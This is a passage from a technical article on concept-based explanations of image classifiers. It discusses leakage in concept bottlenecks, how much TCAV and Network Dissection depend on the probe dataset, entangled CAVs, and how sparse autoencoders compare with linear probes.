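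However, the concept predictions can carry information besides the concepts, a problem called leakage. For example, a bottleneck might have two concepts, "striped" and "four-legged". Zebras and tigers have both, so the concepts alone can't distinguish them. But if the network learns to output 0.9 for "striped" on zebras and 0.8 on tigers, the last step can separate the two classes perfectly. The explanation would then attribute the classification to stripes, although both animals are striped.

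A probe can detect this. The experimenter trains one classifier to predict the class from the true concept labels and another to predict it from the network's concept outputs. In this example, the first would do no better than guessing and the second would be perfect, and the difference in accuracy is due to leakage. Rounding the outputs to 0 or 1 would stop this particular leak, since both animals would get 1. Concept embedding models instead represent each concept with a vector, which can retain information beyond whether the concept is present, as Kůr and colleagues note.

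### Different images, different explanation

Methods that analyse a trained network need a probe dataset, a set of labelled images that defines the concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same scene classifier with two probe datasets, ADE20K and Pascal, and got very different results.

Their simplest method predicts the classifier's answers from the objects people have labelled in each image. For the same classifier, the top concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20K, but plaything and road with Pascal. The two datasets differ in both their photographs and their lists of concepts.

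Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 channels very different labels with ADE20K than with Pascal. One channel was labelled "pool table" with ADE20K (IoU 0.069) and "horse" with Pascal (IoU 0.171). Both values are above the method's cut-off of 0.04 but are still low. If the channel's active area and the area outlined for the concept are equally large, an IoU of 0.069 means they share only 13% of their area, and 0.171 means 29%. Such a label describes a small part of what the channel responds to, so a different label from another dataset is not surprising.

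Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained one CAV on each dataset for 32 concepts common enough to compare. The CAVs detected their concepts well, with average AUCs of 0.92 on ADE20K and 0.88 on Pascal, but the two CAVs for the same concept were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.08. If a class's gradient pointed in a random direction, the two CAVs would give S the same sign only about 53% of the time. Real gradients aren't random, but this shows that we may learn little from one CAV about the other's TCAV score.

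Low similarity doesn't prove that either CAV represents the wrong concept. A classifier's weights also depend on irrelevant features of its training images, such as backgrounds, which differ between the datasets. Testing each CAV on the other dataset's images would be more direct. Konz and colleagues report a related failure in which probes trained on Broden, the collection that includes both datasets, did not generalise well to ImageNet photographs.

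Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. They acknowledge that this is difficult because few large datasets have concept labels. They also acknowledge that they tested each method in only one setting. Following their advice would make an explanation more relevant to the images the network usually processes, but it wouldn't remove correlates that both datasets share.

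### Are the concepts easier to learn than the classes?

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" seems to assume that the network recognises these objects first. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by comparing how well classifiers predict concepts and classes. They used normalised average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the right images above the others and adjusts for how common the right images are. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than any of the five concepts that best explained it, including toilet (39.9%) and shower (18.8%).

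They conclude that explanations should use only easily learnable concepts, because learnability is necessary for an explanation to be correct. The results justify caution, but learnability isn't strictly necessary, because a network can combine several unreliable clues into a more reliable answer. If it detects each of five objects correctly 70% of the time, and the errors are independent, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. The class is then easier to predict than any of the objects, even though the network uses all five.

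The comparison also favours the scene classes, because a network was trained specifically to recognise them, while the concepts got only linear probes on a frozen encoder. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant difference when they used features from a scene classifier instead of an ImageNet one, so the choice of encoder explains little of the gap. Small objects such as a shower or a screen door may still be harder to detect, because a single vector for the whole scene can carry little information about them.

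Another objection to concept-based explanations is that people find them harder to use as the number of concepts grows. In a study with 125 participants, people found 71.7% of the concepts present in an image when they had 8 to check, but only 56.8% when they had 32. People given explanations with 8 concepts identified the network's answer from four options 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for people shown example images instead. Only 6% preferred an explanation with 64 concepts. A probing study can test thousands of concepts without this problem, because nobody has to keep them all in mind to understand one answer.

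### Layers, overlaps and positions

Nicolson and colleagues study three properties that can make a CAV's name misleading.

A CAV applies to one layer. CAVs in two layers are consistent only if adding the first vector in the earlier layer has the same effect as adding the second vector in the later one, for every image. Even a layer that only replaces negative numbers with zero can prevent this. Adding 1 to an input of 2 raises its output by 1, but adding 1 to an input of −3 leaves the output at 0, so no single vector in the next layer reproduces both changes. Most nonlinear layers will fail such a strict definition, but the practical advice to compute CAVs in several layers before making a claim about the whole network is sound.

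A CAV can also be entangled with another concept. Suppose a CAV for "striped" points 0.8 along stripes and 0.6 along red. If more stripes lower a class score at a rate of 0.1 and more red raises it at a rate of 0.5, then S = 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.22. TCAV would count stripes as a positive influence, although they actually lower the score.

The third property is spatial dependence. A CAV trained on images with stripes on the left may represent "stripes on the left" instead of stripes in general.

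To study these effects, Nicolson and colleagues made Elements, a set of drawn images in which they control each object's colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position. This lets them correlate two concepts in the training images and check what happens to the CAVs. They also examined a skin-cancer classifier, where entangled concepts made the TCAV results uninterpretable and the choice of negative images substantially changed what a CAV meant.

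They don't conclude that people should stop using CAVs. Spatial dependence can even be useful, because comparing TCAV scores for stripes on the left and on the right can show whether the network treats position as irrelevant for a class. Kim and colleagues likewise regard overlap between related concepts as natural. They suggest relative CAVs, which come from classifiers that separate one concept from similar ones, such as stripes from dots and mesh. This removes what the textures have in common, but the score then applies to stripes compared with those textures, not stripes in general.

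### The methods side by side

Kůr and colleagues' framework makes the methods easier to compare. It defines a concept as a function that gives every image a value from 0 to 1, and it splits the network into an encoder, which produces the representation, and a prediction head, which turns the representation into an answer. A method then needs a rule for reading the concept from the representation. To explain the network's answer, it also needs a link from the concept to that answer. The table follows this division and adds ordinary probes.

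| Method | Concept labels | How it reads the concept | Link to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes | Weighted sum | None |
| Network Dissection | Outlines | One channel | None |
| Net2Vec | Outlines | Weighted sum of channels | None |
| TCAV | Yes | Weighted sum | Gradient along the CAV |
| Concept activation regions | Yes | Kernel classifier | Association with the class |
| Concept bottleneck model | Yes, in training | One output per concept | The head receives only the concepts |
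| ACE | No | Nearest cluster | TCAV score |
| Sparse autoencoder | No | Weighted sum, negatives set to zero | Rebuilds the representation for the head |

Kůr and colleagues call methods with labels for a finished network "concept detection" and methods without labels "concept discovery". Discovery methods usually have a decoder, which rebuilds the representation from the concepts. This allows a guarantee that detection methods lack:

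error in the answer ≤ L × error in the rebuilt representation,

where L is the most that the head can magnify any change. If L is 3 and the typical error in the representation is 0.2, the typical error in the class scores is at most 0.6. When the representation is rebuilt perfectly, the concepts hold everything the head needs.

Completeness does not measure whether people can understand the concepts. If each coordinate of the representation counted as a concept, the set would be complete by definition but explain nothing. Kůr and colleagues accept that the meaning of concepts needs separate evaluation.

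### Probes and sparse autoencoders

In its standard form, a sparse autoencoder computes the strength of concept i as

aᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·z + bᵢ),

then rebuilds the representation as a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by its aᵢ. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large strengths, so most of them are zero for any one image.

The autoencoder computes each concept as a weighted sum, as a linear probe does, but its weights are trained to reconstruct the representation rather than to predict labels. A linear probe could use the same weights as any one of these concepts, so a standard autoencoder's concept can't detect much that the best linear probe would miss. The autoencoder's advantage is that nobody has to think of the concept first, which is how *Into the Rabbit Hull* found concepts that respond everywhere except on the object.

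An autoencoder can also leave out something that a probe would find easily. For example, a representation might have 100 coordinates of variance 1 and one more that is +0.1 for striped images and −0.1 for plain ones. This last coordinate has a variance of 0.01, only 0.01% of the total. Leaving it out would barely increase the autoencoder's reconstruction error, but a linear probe could decode stripes from it perfectly.

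Kůr and colleagues tested concept discovery methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. When the methods reconstructed the representation just before the final layer, the error in the class scores was about a quarter of its guaranteed maximum. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that hardly affect those scores. The ratio of score error to its maximum was nearly the same for a sparse autoencoder with 50 concepts (0.264) as for principal component analysis (0.261), so sparsity did little to reduce the share of error that affects the scores. These autoencoders had at most 50 concepts, compared with 32,000 in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, and the test didn't compare them with supervised probes.

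A direct comparison would take a labelled concept, use one set of images to choose the autoencoder feature that best matches it, and compare that feature's AUC with a linear probe's on another set. Using separate sets prevents a lucky choice of feature from inflating the score. If the probe's AUC were much higher, that would mean the concept is decodable but the autoencoder hasn't isolated it. Kůr and colleagues also point to SAEBench, which found that better scores on the usual measures for sparse autoencoders don't necessarily make them more useful in practice.

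### Is it circular to probe for visual words?

Basaj and colleagues' visual-word tasks combine concept-based explanations with probes. ACE found the concepts by clustering GoogLeNet's representations, TCAV selected those that matter for GoogLeNet's predictions, and linear probes then tested whether other encoders represent them.

The labels themselves come from a linear rule. A superpixel with GoogLeNet representation z gets the word whose centre c is closest. The squared distance is

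||z − c||² = ||z||² − 2c·z + ||c||²,

and ||z||² is the same for every word, so the closest centre is the one with the highest value of 2c·z − ||c||². That is a weighted sum plus a constant. A linear probe on GoogLeNet's own superpixel representations could therefore reproduce every label perfectly, which would be truly circular.

Basaj and colleagues probed other encoders, so their experiment tests how well a linear probe on one network can reproduce a linear rule on another. It therefore isn't strictly circular.

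In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) compare two networks by testing how well one network's representation predicts the other's concepts. They extract concepts from the first network without labels, then use linear regression to predict each concept's strength from the second network's representation. As a baseline, they also predict the strengths from the first network's own representation. In a replacement test, they substitute the predicted strengths for one concept into the first network and measure how much its outputs change. A concept can be hard to predict from the second network but have little effect on the first network's decisions.

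The same baseline would help with Word Content. A probe on GoogLeNet's vector for a whole photograph would show how well one can detect the words using the network that defined them. The four encoders' scores of 0.76 to 0.80 would be close to the practical limit if that probe reached an AUC of 0.82, but well below it if the probe reached 0.98.

Selecting words by TCAV adds another problem, because many of the selected words probably occur mostly in a few classes. An encoder that represents "police van" may let a probe predict "asphalt" without representing the road. Shuffling the labels within each class would show how much of the score comes from the class alone. ACE also computes TCAV scores for the concepts that Basaj and colleagues left out, so they could run the same probes on low-scoring words that are as common as the selected ones and cover as much area. If the encoders did as well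 on those, the selection would have had little effect on the result.
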